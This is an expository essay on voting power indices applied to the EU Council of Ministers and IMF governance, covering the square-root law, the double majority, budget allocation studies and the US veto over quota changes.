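With five voters, each has a 6/16, or 37.5%, chance of deciding the vote. If we treat everyone as a voter, the chance is about 1 in 790 in Malta, with 397,000 people, and 1 in 11,400 in Germany, with 82.5 million. Germany has 208 times as many people as Malta, but a German is only 14.4 times less likely to decide the vote at home, because the chance falls with the square root of the population. For a German and a Maltese citizen to have the same influence in the EU, Germany's Banzhaf index has to be 14.4 times Malta's. *Penrose's square-root law* therefore says that a state's power in the Council should be proportional to the square root of its population.

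The table applies this standard to Paterson's Banzhaf figures by dividing each state's index by the square root of its population, then scaling the results so that Germany's is 1.

| Influence of one citizen of | Nice | Double majority |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| Poland | 1.40 | 0.73 |
| Czech Republic | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| Malta | 1.75 | 1.92 |

A Pole had 40% more influence than a German under Nice, and has 27% less under the double majority.

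*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) gives an example of how weights proportional to population, which many people expect to be fair, can let a proposal pass when most people oppose it. A union of 100 million people has one state of 49 million, three of 16 million and three of 1 million. A proposal has the support of 25 million people in the largest state, 4 million in each middle-sized state and two thirds of the people in each small one, which makes 39 million in total. The largest state and the three small ones vote yes. They are four of the seven states and have 52% of the population, so the proposal passes a double majority with both thresholds at 50%. The largest state's vote counts all 49 million of its people in favour, including the 24 million who oppose the proposal. With square-root weights of 7, 4 and 1, the same four states have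 10 votes of 22, and the proposal fails.

Square-root weights are not enough by themselves, because power also depends on the quota. A state decides the result when the others' yes votes fall short of the quota by no more than that state's own weight. With many members tossing coins, the possible totals form a bell curve centred on half the votes. Power matches weight if the curve is nearly a straight line around the quota, since a state with twice the weight then has about twice the chance. A bell curve is straightest one standard deviation from its centre, which puts the quota at

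$$q = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{\sum N_i}}{\sum \sqrt{N_i}}\right)$$

where *Nᵢ* is the population of state *i*. This gives about 62% for the 25 members of 2004 and 61.5% for 27. At 62%, every state's normalised Banzhaf index agreed with its weight to within about 0.01 percentage points.

The press called square-root weights with this quota the *Jagiellonian Compromise*, after the authors' university in Kraków. The ability to act would have been 16.6% with 25 members. It would approach 15.9% as more states joined, whereas with a fixed quota of 71% it falls towards zero.

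The proposal assumes that people vote as if by tossing coins. Życzkowski and Słomczyński acknowledge that if all the citizens of a country held the same opinion, weights should be proportional to population, but they reply that the similarity of opinions varies by issue and over time, which makes it hard to build into a lasting rule. Election results fit the coin-toss model badly, and Paterson rejected both the square-root law and the Banzhaf index. The choice of quota also depends on the index, since no quota makes power match weight in this way under the Shapley-Shubik index.

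### What Poland asked for in 2007

Square-root weights had political support before 2007. Sweden made a similar proposal in 2000, and a group of voting power experts wrote to the EU's governments in 2004 to support them. Poland campaigned at the Brussels summit of June 2007 with the slogan "The square root or death", but *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) records that the campaign had no visible success. With 27 members, the Jagiellonian Compromise would have given Poland about 6.5% of the power by the normalised Banzhaf index, compared with 7.4% under Nice and 5.9% under the double majority. Germany would have had 9.5%, compared with 11.9% under the double majority.

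Poland instead got a delay in the double majority. The Constitutional Treaty would have introduced it in 2009, but the Lisbon Treaty postponed it to November 2014. From then until the end of March 2017, any member state could ask for a vote under the Nice rules.

The governments also revived an arrangement named after the Greek city of Ioannina. Since April 2017, opponents of a decision have been able to make the Council keep looking for a compromise for a reasonable time if they have 55% of the states or people needed for a blocking minority. That means eight states or about 19% of the population, and Germany and Ireland together have enough people. The opponents can delay a decision but not prevent it.

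### Changing the thresholds

The 55% (states) and 65% (population) thresholds could also be changed. Petróczy and Csató calculated the Shapley-Shubik index of all 27 current members for every population threshold from 51% to 80% and every requirement from 11 to 20 states. They chose that index because they think governments' positions in the Council are similar rather than independent, and for the same reason they compare a state's power with its population rather than the square root of its population. By this standard, 20 states with only a quarter of the EU's people have more than their share of power. Poland does worst, with 6.8% of the power for 8.4% of the population. Poland was right that the double majority would reduce its power, whichever index one uses.

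Romania and the Netherlands, with about 4% of the population each, have little reason to care about the thresholds because their power is nearly the same under almost any combination. Larger states generally gain from a higher population threshold and smaller ones from a higher threshold for the number of states, and for these two the effects nearly cancel out.

In September 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed setting both thresholds at 60%, as part of a plan that would also extend majority voting to more subjects. The group did not examine how this would affect voting power. The change is larger than it looks, because a proposal would need 17 states instead of 15 (60% of 27 is 16.2). Petróczy and Csató found that the share of coalitions that win would fall from 13.2% to 8.4%, and that power would shift strongly towards the small states.

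The states requirement alone would make decisions harder to pass. Only 12.4% of all possible coalitions have 17 or more members, so even with no population threshold, fewer coalitions would win than do today.

Lowering the thresholds would make decisions easier, and no state would lose much power. With 14 states and 61% of the population, 20.8% of coalitions would win, and Spain would lose the most, about 2% of its present power. With 13 states and 57%, 30.1% would win, and Germany would lose the most, about 3%. The size of these losses matters because every member state must agree to a treaty change. Even so, every rule that makes decisions easier reduces the power either of most states or of states with most of the people.

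### Brexit

The United Kingdom's departure in 2020 changed the balance of power, although the voting rule stayed the same. Petróczy and Csató cite eight studies that found the departure mainly favoured large states. The UK had about an eighth of the EU's population, so each remaining state's share of the population grew by about a seventh. Germany's share rose by more than 2 percentage points and Malta's by less than 0.02. The required number of states also fell, from 16 of 28 to 15 of 27, which made small states' support slightly less necessary.

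Since Brexit, large states can also block a proposal more easily. Germany, Spain and Poland now have 37.6% of the population, so they can block one with any fourth state, even Malta. Before Brexit they had about 33% and needed a larger partner.

Another exit would have the opposite effect and help the small countries. With 26 members, 55% would still round up to 15 states, so the states requirement would be harder to meet. Admitting one new member would also help them, because the requirement would rise to 16 of 28 states.

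In this argument, the indices were most useful for finding things that are hard to see in a treaty text, such as these effects of rounding, a state whose vote never counts, or a condition that excludes almost nothing. Scholars who disagree about the right index can still agree on these findings, because they come from listing the coalitions that can pass a proposal. They can't agree as easily on how much power Germany ought to have, because the square-root law and its rivals depend on assumptions about how alike the citizens of one country are.

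## Did voting power predict who got their way in the EU Council?

Voting power can't be observed directly, but EU payments to each member state are public. If votes in the Council bring influence, a state with more voting power should get a larger share of the budget than its needs alone would explain. Economists have tested this on more than three decades of budgets. Testing it on laws is harder because ministers rarely outvote each other.

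### Sharing out the budget

Most of the EU budget goes back to the member states. In 2005 the EU spent €119 billion, 43% of it on agriculture and 36% on structural programmes, which are meant to help poorer regions. The budget must balance and has a ceiling, so extra money for one country usually means less for the others.

Widgrén (2006), in *Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU*, contrasts two explanations of who gets what. On the *needs view*, the money follows farming and low incomes, as the EU's declared policies say it should. On the *power politics view*, each minister uses the country's votes to bring home as much as possible. If the budget is a prize that governments divide in this way, each country's share should equal its Shapley-Shubik index. The test is a simple regression:

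$$S_{it} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{SSI}_{it} + u_{it}$$

*S* is the budget share of country *i* in period *t*, SSI is its Shapley-Shubik index, and *u* is the part of the share that the index doesn't explain. If voting power explained budget shares completely except for random variation, α would be 0 and β would be 1.

The data run from 1976 to 2001. Widgrén and his co-author Heikki Kauppi averaged each country's share over each period of constant membership (9, 10, 12 and then 15 states), which gave 46 observations. They estimated β at 1.12 and α at −0.01, and neither differs significantly from the prediction. When they added a variable for France and Germany, β fell to 1.003. Those two countries each received 2.9 percentage points more of the budget than their votes account for, which Widgrén attributes to their close cooperation.

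This regression leaves out need. Kauppi and Widgrén (2004) included both power and need, and attributed at least 60% of spending to power and the rest to declared policy goals. The power share rose to as much as 90% when they used indices that allow states with similar preferences to vote together. Antonakakis and colleagues cite *Voting rules and budget allocation in the enlarged EU* (Kauppi and Widgrén, 2007) for the finding that voting power explains almost 90% of the variance in budget shares. This second figure measures how closely budget shares follow the index, not how much of the money power accounts for.

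The 90% figure from 2004 is less reliable than the 60%. To allow for some countries having similar preferences, Kauppi and Widgrén split the 15 members into two camps in every possible way. If one camp had a 70% chance of supporting a proposal, for example, the other had 30%. They calculated an index for each of the 32,768 splits and ran a regression on each. France and Germany were in the same camp in 95 of the 100 splits that fitted best, which is plausible, but the best of 32,768 regressions will fit well partly by luck.

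The needs view also has problems. According to Widgrén, the largest 1.5% of farms received 27% of the farm money, while the smallest 52% received 4%. Farm income and national income together also did not predict how much each country got.

### More years and another index

In *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz (2016) extended the data to 2012 and concluded that voting power matters, but less than the earlier studies had found. Their 2015 working paper of the same title uses 575 yearly observations and measures a country's need by its share of EU farm output and its income per person relative to the EU average.

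The paper made two main changes. It added statistical models designed for shares, because an ordinary regression ignores the fact that a budget share can't be below 0% or above 100%. It also tried the *nucleolus*, a rule for dividing a sum that makes the least satisfied coalition as well off as possible.

The nucleolus differs from the Shapley-Shubik index even for the six-member Council of 1958. The three large states could pass a proposal together, and so could two of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the first group 70% of the power and the second 76.7%. The nucleolus gives each large state 25% and Belgium and the Netherlands 12.5% each, so both groups have 75%. The nucleolus can also give nothing to a state whose vote sometimes matters. In the nine-member Council of 1973, it gave the four large states 25% each and the other five zero.

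In the table, an effect of 0.5 means a country with 10 percentage points more power (or farm output) gets 5 points more of the budget.

| Data and method | Effect of voting power | Effect of farming |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–2001, Shapley-Shubik, ordinary regression | 0.545–0.645 | 0.387–0.405 |
| 1976–2012, Shapley-Shubik, ordinary regression | 0.545 | 0.352 |
| 1976–2012, Shapley-Shubik, model for shares | 0.426 | 0.205 |
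| 1976–2012, nucleolus, ordinary regression | 0.221 | 0.504 |
| 1976–2012, nucleolus, model for shares | 0.161 | 0.237 |

The first row restates Kauppi and Widgrén's results and shows where a 60–40 split could come from. The states' power shares add up to 100%, as do their farm shares, so effects of about 0.6 and 0.4 mean that the states divide about 60% of the budget in proportion to power and 40% in proportion to farming.

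The effects of the two indices are not directly comparable, because the nucleolus varies more from state to state. It is fairer to compare the effects of being one standard deviation above the average. In the models for budget shares that use the Shapley-Shubik index, this adds 2.0 points of the budget for power and 1.5 for farming. With the nucleolus, it adds 1.0 for power and 1.7 for farming. So whether power or farming seems to matter more depends on the index. However, if the budget shares take account of the United Kingdom's rebate and similar refunds, power matters more on either index.

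*Key drivers of EU budget allocation* also reports that models with a power index did better than models with the states' raw voting weights. This is the paper's best evidence that calculating an index adds something to counting votes. Models with the Banzhaf index fitted about as well overall as those with other indices, but many of their other variables were no longer significant.

A good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because nearly anything that grows with the size of a country will predict its budget share quite well. The ordinary regressions explain between 84% and 88% of the variation in budget shares, even though the nucleolus and the Shapley-Shubik index differ sharply for small states. The equations have no variable for population, so some of the effect attributed to the power index may come from large countries having more people to spend money on.

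### The 2004 enlargement

The EU's 2004 enlargement tested the power politics view on data it had not been fitted to. Most of the ten new members were small, and small states had more power than their populations would suggest. Under the Nice rules, the ten had about 26% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, but their contributions would make up only 5% of the budget. Widgrén calculated that they would gain €20.1 billion a year at the older members' expense if receipts followed power. In 2005, their first full year of membership, they gained €4.0 billion.

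Widgrén also used the model to compare voting rules. He estimated that enlargement would cost the older members €17.7 billion a year under the Constitutional Treaty and €22.8 billion under the old weights, with the other rules he tried in between. That €5.1 billion range is less than a third of the model's error for 2005, so it is hard to rely on the model for choosing between rules, which is what Widgrén thought it was good for.

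He argued that the model makes long-term predictions and that the planned payments to the new members were already rising. He also pointed out that the older members had settled much of the matter in advance. According to a column on VoxEU, the EU passes its annual budgets by qualified majority, but its multi-year spending plans need unanimity. The older members had agreed the plan for 2000–2006 before the newcomers had a vote, and that plan capped a country's support at 4% of its national income.

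The calculation therefore applied to the wrong decision. By the time ministers voted on the 2005 budget, the plan had fixed most of what they could have fought over. An index of the unanimous decision would not have predicted the outcome either, since it gives Malta as much power as Germany, and nobody expects them to receive the same amount. Under unanimity, the consequences of failed talks matter more. Widgrén expected something like the existing plan to continue if talks failed, which weakened the newcomers' position in the next round too.

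Political scientists have since found that budget shares rise with voting power, but that new members get less. They have also found that governments bargain harder and get more shortly before an election, which an index can't reflect because elections aren't part of the voting rule.

### Laws that pass unanimously

The Council rarely takes a formal vote, and most of the votes it publishes are unanimous. Both voting power indices assume far less agreement. If members voted by coin toss, as in the Banzhaf index's model, they would almost never be unanimous. Even on the Shapley-Shubik index's assumptions, at most a quarter of successful proposals would pass unanimously.

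As in the Security Council, bargaining before the vote explains much of this agreement. Even when a proposal has enough support to pass, ministers often delay the vote to win over the remaining opponents. A published vote therefore shows ministers' positions at the end of the negotiation, so a minister who got everything they wanted and one who gave up may both have voted yes.

Widgrén argues that the voting rule still matters because governments bargain "in the shadow of a vote". A minister who knows that the others could pass the law without her will settle for a small concession, while one whose vote they need can hold out for more. This sensible argument explains how an index could predict budget shares even though ministers seldom vote on them, but it also means that voting records can't show whether the index is right.

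### Success and influence

Another approach is to ask experts where each government stood at the start of a negotiation and compare these positions with the final law. A government whose position is close to the law was successful, but it may not have had influence, since it might have wanted what most of the others wanted.

Napel and Widgrén make this distinction precise in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*. They model the EU's consultation procedure, in which the Council can accept a European Commission proposal by qualified majority but can amend it only unanimously, as in 1958. The EU now uses this procedure mainly for competition law. For most other laws, the European Parliament must also agree.

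Suppose the Council is deciding how strict a pollution limit should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The current law is at 0, and the governments' preferred limits range from 2 to 10. The Commission wants a stricter limit and needs one more government's vote. That government prefers 4 but, as in Erik Voeten's example of a military intervention, it will accept anything up to 8, which is as far from 4 as the current law is.

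- If the Commission wants 5, it proposes 5 and the law passes. The government is only 1 point away from what it wanted. But if it had preferred 4.5 instead, the law would have been the same.
- If the Commission wants 10, it proposes 8, the most that the government will accept. The government is now 4 points away from what it wanted. If it had preferred 4.5, it would have accepted a limit of 9, and the law would have changed by a whole point.

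The government is more successful in the first case and more influential in the second. The indices could therefore be right about influence even if voting power didn't predict success. If it did predict success, that would be only indirect evidence of influence, because a large state might succeed just because the Commission shares its views.

### The Commission as proposer

Napel and Widgrén used this model to check whether the traditional indices go wrong by leaving out the Commission. They drew random positions for 27 governments, 27 commissioners and the current law, worked out which law would result, and repeated this a billion times. They counted how often a small change in a government's position would have changed the resulting law.

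The answer depends on what the Commission wants. In one version, it takes the position of a randomly chosen commissioner, who is independent of the governments. In the other, each commissioner shares the views of their home government and the Commission decides by majority, so its position is the median of the governments' positions. The table shows each state's share of the Council's influence under the double majority for the 27 members of 2009, which included the United Kingdom.

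| State | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik | Model with independent Commission | Model with Commission at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11.5% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 17.7% |
| Poland | 5.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| Czech Republic | 2.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Malta | 1.6% | 0.75% | 0.76% | 0.28% |

The shares are almost the same as on the Shapley-Shubik index if the Commission is independent, but Malta loses nearly two thirds of its share if the Commission is at the median. When Malta is decisive, usually as the fifteenth state in favour, its position tends to be near the middle. A Commission that is also near the middle can often pass exactly what it wants, so a small change in Malta's position makes no difference. Germany's position is usually further from the middle when it is decisive.

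The model and the Banzhaf index also give different results for the move from the Nice rules to the double majority. In the model with an independent Commission, the chance that some government's position affects the law hardly changes (29.8% before and 29.4% after). The sum of all states' Banzhaf indices, however, rises from 0.42 to 1.71, which suggests that the states became far more influential. The Commission's chance of affecting the law rises from 16.9% to 27.4% in the model, because the double majority is easier to satisfy and the Commission can pass its own preferred version more often.

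The close match with the Shapley-Shubik index shows that leaving out the Commission need not distort the states' relative power, though it badly distorts the Council's total power. Because both calculations treat all the members' positions as random, the match can't show whether Germany really has twenty times as much influence as Malta.

### Using governments' real positions

Real governments' positions aren't random, and several researchers have tried to include them in a voting power index. Passarelli and Barr, whose 2007 model Napel and Widgrén discuss, inferred governments' positions from Eurobarometer surveys of public opinion. In this model, a state is likely to support a proposal close to its own position, whatever the current law is. Oddly, this means a state may vote against an improvement because it is too small, or for a change that makes things worse.

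The more recent *status quo index* avoids this problem. Each state votes for a proposal if it prefers the proposal to the current law. A state has power if its vote would then decide the result and it is flexible enough to vote either way. The positions come from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place national parties on a scale for each policy. A government's position is the average of its parties' positions, and the Commission's proposals come from the average position of the commissioners' national parties. To allow for uncertainty, the calculation draws 100,000 sets of positions for each policy.

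This index gives very different results from the voting rule alone. States with small populations usually have no power at all. France and Germany usually have the most, and Poland has a lot for its size. France and the United Kingdom had almost the same population, so any a priori index gave them almost the same power. On this index the United Kingdom had much less, because its position was often extreme. After Brexit, Poland loses influence on some issues, although it is one of the biggest winners when only the voting rule is considered.

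No state has any power on the question of whether the EU should have more authority over national budgets. The Commission is in favour, but so many governments are opposed that no single one could change the result. The opposed governments get exactly the result they want, but none of them has any influence over it.

These results depend heavily on rough assumptions. The survey has no question about where the current law is, so the index puts it at the middle of each scale. A state tends to be powerful if its position is about halfway between the current law and the proposal, so a different guess about the current law would favour different states. Flexibility is also a guess, based on how much the experts disagree about a government's position.

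Kleinowski's model, which Petróczy and Csató describe, needs less information. Instead of assuming that all coalitions are equally likely, it excludes some based on the Commission's role in setting the agenda. In this model, the seven most populous countries became much better able to form a blocking coalition in the Council after Brexit. The population figures alone suggest the same, so the finding does not depend on the details of the model.

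Replacing random votes with more realistic ones helps most with contested laws, where it matters a great deal who agrees with whom. It does not fix the failed prediction about enlargement, because those payments depended on an earlier decision. It also does not account for bargaining across several issues at once, which is routine in the Council. In the early years of the Community, France wanted generous farm support and Germany cared more about the common market. According to a history that Widgrén cites, Germany accepted an expensive farm policy in exchange for that market. An index that treats each proposal as a separate vote cannot represent a deal like this, even if every government's position is entered correctly.

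## What do the indices show about the IMF, and what do they miss?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency, and its 191 members have votes roughly in proportion to the money they put in. The United States has 16.5% of the votes, far more than any other member. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) puts the United States' normalised Banzhaf index at 23.3% for ordinary decisions but only 2.9% for the most important ones, which it can veto on its own. The index seems to give the lowest score to this veto, the power that American governments have defended most carefully.

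### Quotas, boards and majorities

Each IMF member has a *quota*, which depends mainly on the size of its economy. The quota determines how much the member pays in, influences how much it can borrow, and gives it one vote per 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account, worth about $1.34 each in December 2023). Every member also gets the same number of *basic votes*, because the founders wanted to acknowledge that states are legally equal.

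Basic votes made up 11.5% of all votes in 1946. Their number stayed at 250 per member while quotas grew, so by 1999 they were 2.1% of the total. A reform that took effect in 2011 raised them to 5.5%, which now gives each member about 1,450. Nearly all of Tuvalu's 1,477 votes are basic votes. Ethiopia has 0.06% of the quotas and 0.09% of the votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026).

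Members use these votes in two bodies. Each country has one seat on the Board of Governors, usually held by its finance minister or central bank governor. This board admits members, changes quotas and can force a country to leave. It delegates most other business, including loans, to the Executive Board, which had 24 directors in 1999. The largest members have a director each, and the others form groups that each elect one. A group's director must cast all its votes the same way, even if its members disagree.

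Italy had 3.3% of the votes in 1999, but its director cast 4.3% on behalf of a group of Mediterranean countries. Italy had more than half of the group's votes, so if the group settled its position by majority vote, Italy would have all the voting power within it. Leech and Leech (2003), in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*, estimated a country's power on the Executive Board by multiplying its power within its group by the group's power on the board. Small European countries did very well, especially Belgium and the Netherlands. But not every group decides by majority vote. The Scandinavian countries, for example, choose their director by rotation.

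Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. Some financial decisions, such as setting the interest rate on loans, need 70% of all votes, and the most important, such as changing quotas, need 85%. Under the 70% and 85% rules, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the United States withholds its 16.5%, the other 190 members have only 83.5% between them, so any decision that needs 85% fails.

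Any group with more than 15% of the votes can also block decisions that need an 85% majority. Japan, Germany and France together have 15.5%, while Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa fall just short with 14.2%. Quota changes need 85% too, so the United States can block any change that would end its veto by taking its share below 15%. When the IMF began, the highest requirement was 80% and the United States had a third of the votes. Members raised the requirement to 85% in 1969 so that the United States could contribute a smaller share of the money and keep its veto.

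### More power than votes

Leech (1998), in *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund*, calculated both main indices for every year from 1946 to 1996. On the Executive Board of 1946, the United States had 33.2% of the votes, but for ordinary decisions it had 43.2% of the power by the Shapley-Shubik index and 48.8% by the normalised Banzhaf index. The United Kingdom had the second-largest vote, at 15.9%, but only 12.5% of the power by the Shapley-Shubik index and 8.6% by the normalised Banzhaf index.

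The gap between votes and power narrowed as the American share of the votes fell, but it didn't close. *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) uses the 1999 votes, of which the United States had 17.55%. The normalised Banzhaf index for the United States was 25.4% on the Board of Governors and 22.3% on the Executive Board. All the other members had a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes.

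The United States gains because the other members' votes largely cancel out. Those members now have 83.5% of the votes, so if each tossed a coin to decide its vote, their yes votes would average about 42% of all votes. The American vote decides the result when that share is between 33.5% and 50%. With 190 members, the share is rarely far from its average, and it falls in that range about three times in four. Japan has 6.1% of the votes, over a third as many as the United States, but its vote would be decisive only about one time in six.

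This advantage depends on there being no other large bloc. Leech calculated that if the 15 EU countries had voted together in 1996, they would have had 28.8% of the votes and 39.7% of the power by the normalised Banzhaf index. The United States would still have had 17.8% of the votes, but its power would have fallen from 27.0% to 5.9%. By the Shapley-Shubik index, its power would have fallen only from 21.0% to 16.0%.

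### Blocking and starting

Raising the required majority reduces the American share of power. On the 1999 Board of Governors it was 25.4% at a simple majority, 15.9% at 60% and 3.6% at 85%. At 85%, Japan's share was also 3.6%, although Japan had little more than a third of the American votes and no veto.

Coleman's work on the power of collectivities provides an explanation. Besides the ability to act, he defined two measures for individual members. The *power to block* is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member left. The *power to start action* is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined. If a member has *η* swings and *ω* of the 2ⁿ possible coalitions win, then

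$$\text{power to block} = \frac{\eta}{\omega}, \qquad \text{power to start action} = \frac{\eta}{2^n-\omega}$$

Both measures count the same swings but divide them by different totals. With a simple majority, half of all coalitions win, so both measures equal the Banzhaf index. As the required majority rises, fewer coalitions win and more lose, so the measures diverge. The Banzhaf index is always their harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller one when they differ.

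Leech calculated these measures for the Board of Governors of 1999.

| Majority needed | Ability to act | US power to block | US power to start action | Japan's power to block | Japan's power to start action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 21.9% | 98.3% | 27.6% | 41.1% | 11.6% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 99.99% | 3.3% | 79.4% | 2.6% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% | 0.001% |

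When a decision needs 85% of the votes, the United States can block it, but adding its vote can hardly ever get it passed, because a proposal without US support nearly always lacks many other votes too. Only about one possible coalition in 80,000 reaches 85%. The normalised index doesn't show how hard it is to pass a proposal, because its shares always add up to 100%.

John Maynard Keynes, who led the British negotiators in the talks that created the IMF, foresaw this without using a power index. In 1943 the Americans wanted a four-fifths majority for a few major decisions, while Keynes preferred simple majorities. He told the House of Lords that gold-producing countries might use the American rule to stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. He wrote to the economist Jacob Viner that the rule would limit the power of the United States to make desired changes "as much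 as it would increase its power to stop undesired changes".

Leech concluded that Keynes was right and that the United States should support simple majorities for all decisions. It could still block 76% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, and it could get its own proposals passed much more easily. This is good advice for a government that wants to change the IMF. But the United States shaped most of the IMF's rules, and a government that likes the existing rules loses little if nobody can change them. Most decisions also already need only a simple majority. The United States has its veto on the decisions where being outvoted would harm it most, and a 24% chance of failing to block one of those might be too high.

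The case for Keynes's view is also weaker on the Shapley-Shubik index. For the Executive Board of 1946, US power on that index rises slightly as the majority requirement rises, to a peak of 45.4% at a 70% majority. At the 80% majority that the founders chose for major decisions, US power falls to 31.9% on the Shapley-Shubik index and 16.9% on the normalised Banzhaf index.

The two indices differ even more at an 85% threshold. For the 1996 Board of Governors, the normalised Banzhaf index gives the United States and Japan 3.1% each, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives them 19.1% and 5.8%. In the Banzhaf calculation, Japan is nearly as good at blocking as the United States because coin-toss voting produces very few coalitions that win by a wide margin, and a coalition that barely reaches 85% fails if it loses any sizeable member.

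Real votes can be less close. In December 2023, the Board of Governors approved an increase in quotas with 92.9% of the votes, 7.9 points more than the required 85% (Kipruto 2023, *IMF greenlights 50% quota boost for global financial stability*). Japan has the second-largest vote, 6.1%, so the United States was the only member that could have defeated the increase by itself. Leech preferred the Banzhaf index partly because members' power under the Shapley-Shubik index seemed to become equal too slowly as the required majority rises. He later also cited his own study of company shareholders. But a vote like the one in 2023 is a reason to think that the Shapley-Shubik index describes the 85% rule better.

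### Fewer votes and more power

A member's power can rise when its share of the votes falls, as Luxembourg's did when Greece joined the European Community in 1981. This can also happen without a new member. If three members' votes change from 55, 30 and 15 to 48, 40 and 12 under simple majority, the largest member no longer controls every decision, and the smallest member's share of the power rises from zero to a third.

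Dreyer and Schotter showed in 1980 that the changes proposed in the Second Amendment to the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, would have given some countries a smaller share of the votes but more power. Petróczy reports that this was true of 38 countries by the Banzhaf index. Fischer and Schotter had already proved in 1978 that no distribution of votes can rule out this paradox in a body with at least seven members, or at least four under simple majority.

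Leech also found that the British share of the votes rose in 1947 while British power fell on both indices. In 1966 the share rose again, and British power on the Board of Governors rose according to the Shapley-Shubik index but fell according to the Banzhaf index. These effects were small, but they mattered mainly because governments bargain hard over vote shares, even though a slightly larger share doesn't guarantee a country more influence.

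### Matching power to votes

Petróczy looked for the majority requirement that would bring members' power closest to their share of the votes. She calculated the normalised Banzhaf index of all 191 members on the Board of Governors for requirements from 50% to 87%, and measured the gap between power and votes in several ways. The total gap was smallest at about 58%, where the United States would have 16.9% of the power and 16.5% of the votes. The largest proportional gap for any one country was smallest at 60%, where it was about 15%, for Djibouti.

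The formula behind the Jagiellonian Compromise, the square-root plan that Poland took to the EU summit in 2007, gives a similar answer. For the IMF's voting weights, it puts the best majority requirement at 60.9%. Both methods assume that members vote as if by tossing coins, so they are not independent evidence that real decisions would be fairer.

A higher requirement would also make decisions harder to pass. The ability to act would fall from about 50% to 26.2% at a requirement of 58%, and to 20.5% at 60%. The alternative is to keep the simple majority and change how votes are allocated. Leech calculated that in 1999 the United States would have needed 14.1% of the votes to have 17.55% of the power over ordinary decisions, and 69.8% of the votes to have the same share of power over decisions that require an 85% majority.

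Petróczy argues that a majority requirement is usually easier to change than voting weights, since weights reflect economic size or past agreements. That is doubtful in the IMF, where changing the requirement means amending the Articles. An amendment needs the support of three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes, so the United States would have to agree. Its share of power over ordinary decisions would fall by more than a quarter, but it might still accept because its power to block them would rise to about 98% at a 60% requirement.

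It's also not obvious that power should match votes. Clark's 2017 study, which Petróczy cites, found that vote shares from 1951 to 2010 reflected military alliances and social networks as well as economic size. Leech and Leech pointed out that Canada and China had the same number of votes in 2003, although China had a larger population and more economic output by both measures they used. China now has 6.1% of the votes and Canada has 2.2%.

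### The veto and the US Congress

The IMF has to review quotas at least every five years. The 2023 vote concluded the 16th review with a 50% increase for every member, SDR 238.6 billion ($320 billion) in total (IMF, 2023). Since every quota would rise by the same proportion, no country's share or power index would change.

The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas have also consented in writing. By October 29, 2025, 132 members with 72.8% had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States was not among them. It has about 17.4% of the quotas, so the others can't reach 85% without it.

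The American government supported the increase. The United States must have voted for it in 2023, since 92.9% of the vote was in favour. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2026 asked Congress to approve it, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder*. Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said she was optimistic that Congress would do so that year. The IMF had already moved the deadline for consent to May 2026, and then to November 15. On October 14, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

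Congress had also held up the 14th review, which members agreed to in 2010 and which took effect only in 2016. Indices of the IMF's members treat the United States as one voter and leave out Congress, which has no seat there. But the Treasury can vote for a quota increase that Congress then declines to approve.

The delay has hurt the IMF less than the 85% rule might suggest, because it can borrow from its members instead. IMF staff said in October 2025 that it had adequate resources, since most lenders had extended their loan agreements. A member's share of this lending also need not match its share of the votes. Japan provides 18.4% of the New Arrangements to Borrow, a shared credit line for the IMF, but has only 6.1% of the votes.

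The 17th review could change members' shares. The IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (2026) say members have agreed to work on a new quota formula. Under the principles, shares should better reflect countries' positions in the world economy, but no country's share should change too much in a single review, and the poorest members should keep theirs. Bessent also wants a new formula, and wants future quota increases to depend on how much money the IMF needs. Any new distribution will need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block one it dislikes.

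### Decisions without votes

The Executive Board rarely takes a formal vote. Directors talk until they reach a consensus, partly to avoid confrontation. Leech argues that votes still shape the outcome, because directors know who would win a vote and bargain accordingly. Widgrén made the same argument about the EU Council, and it is just as hard to test for the IMF.

Some of the IMF's most stable practices don't follow from its voting rules. The Executive Board elects the managing director by majority, yet every managing director so far has been European, under an informal understanding that a European leads the IMF and an American leads the World Bank. No one would expect this from an index that gives the United States over a fifth of the power on the Board.

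In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argued that the IMF has formal rules for ordinary times and informal ones for exceptional cases. When an important American interest is at stake, the United States can intervene through its access to the IMF's management and staff. The other members accept this because an IMF without the United States would be worth much less to them. In return, the United States accepts fewer votes than its economic weight would justify. In 2003, it had 32.9% of the world's economic output at market prices and 17.1% of the votes, according to Leech and Leech.

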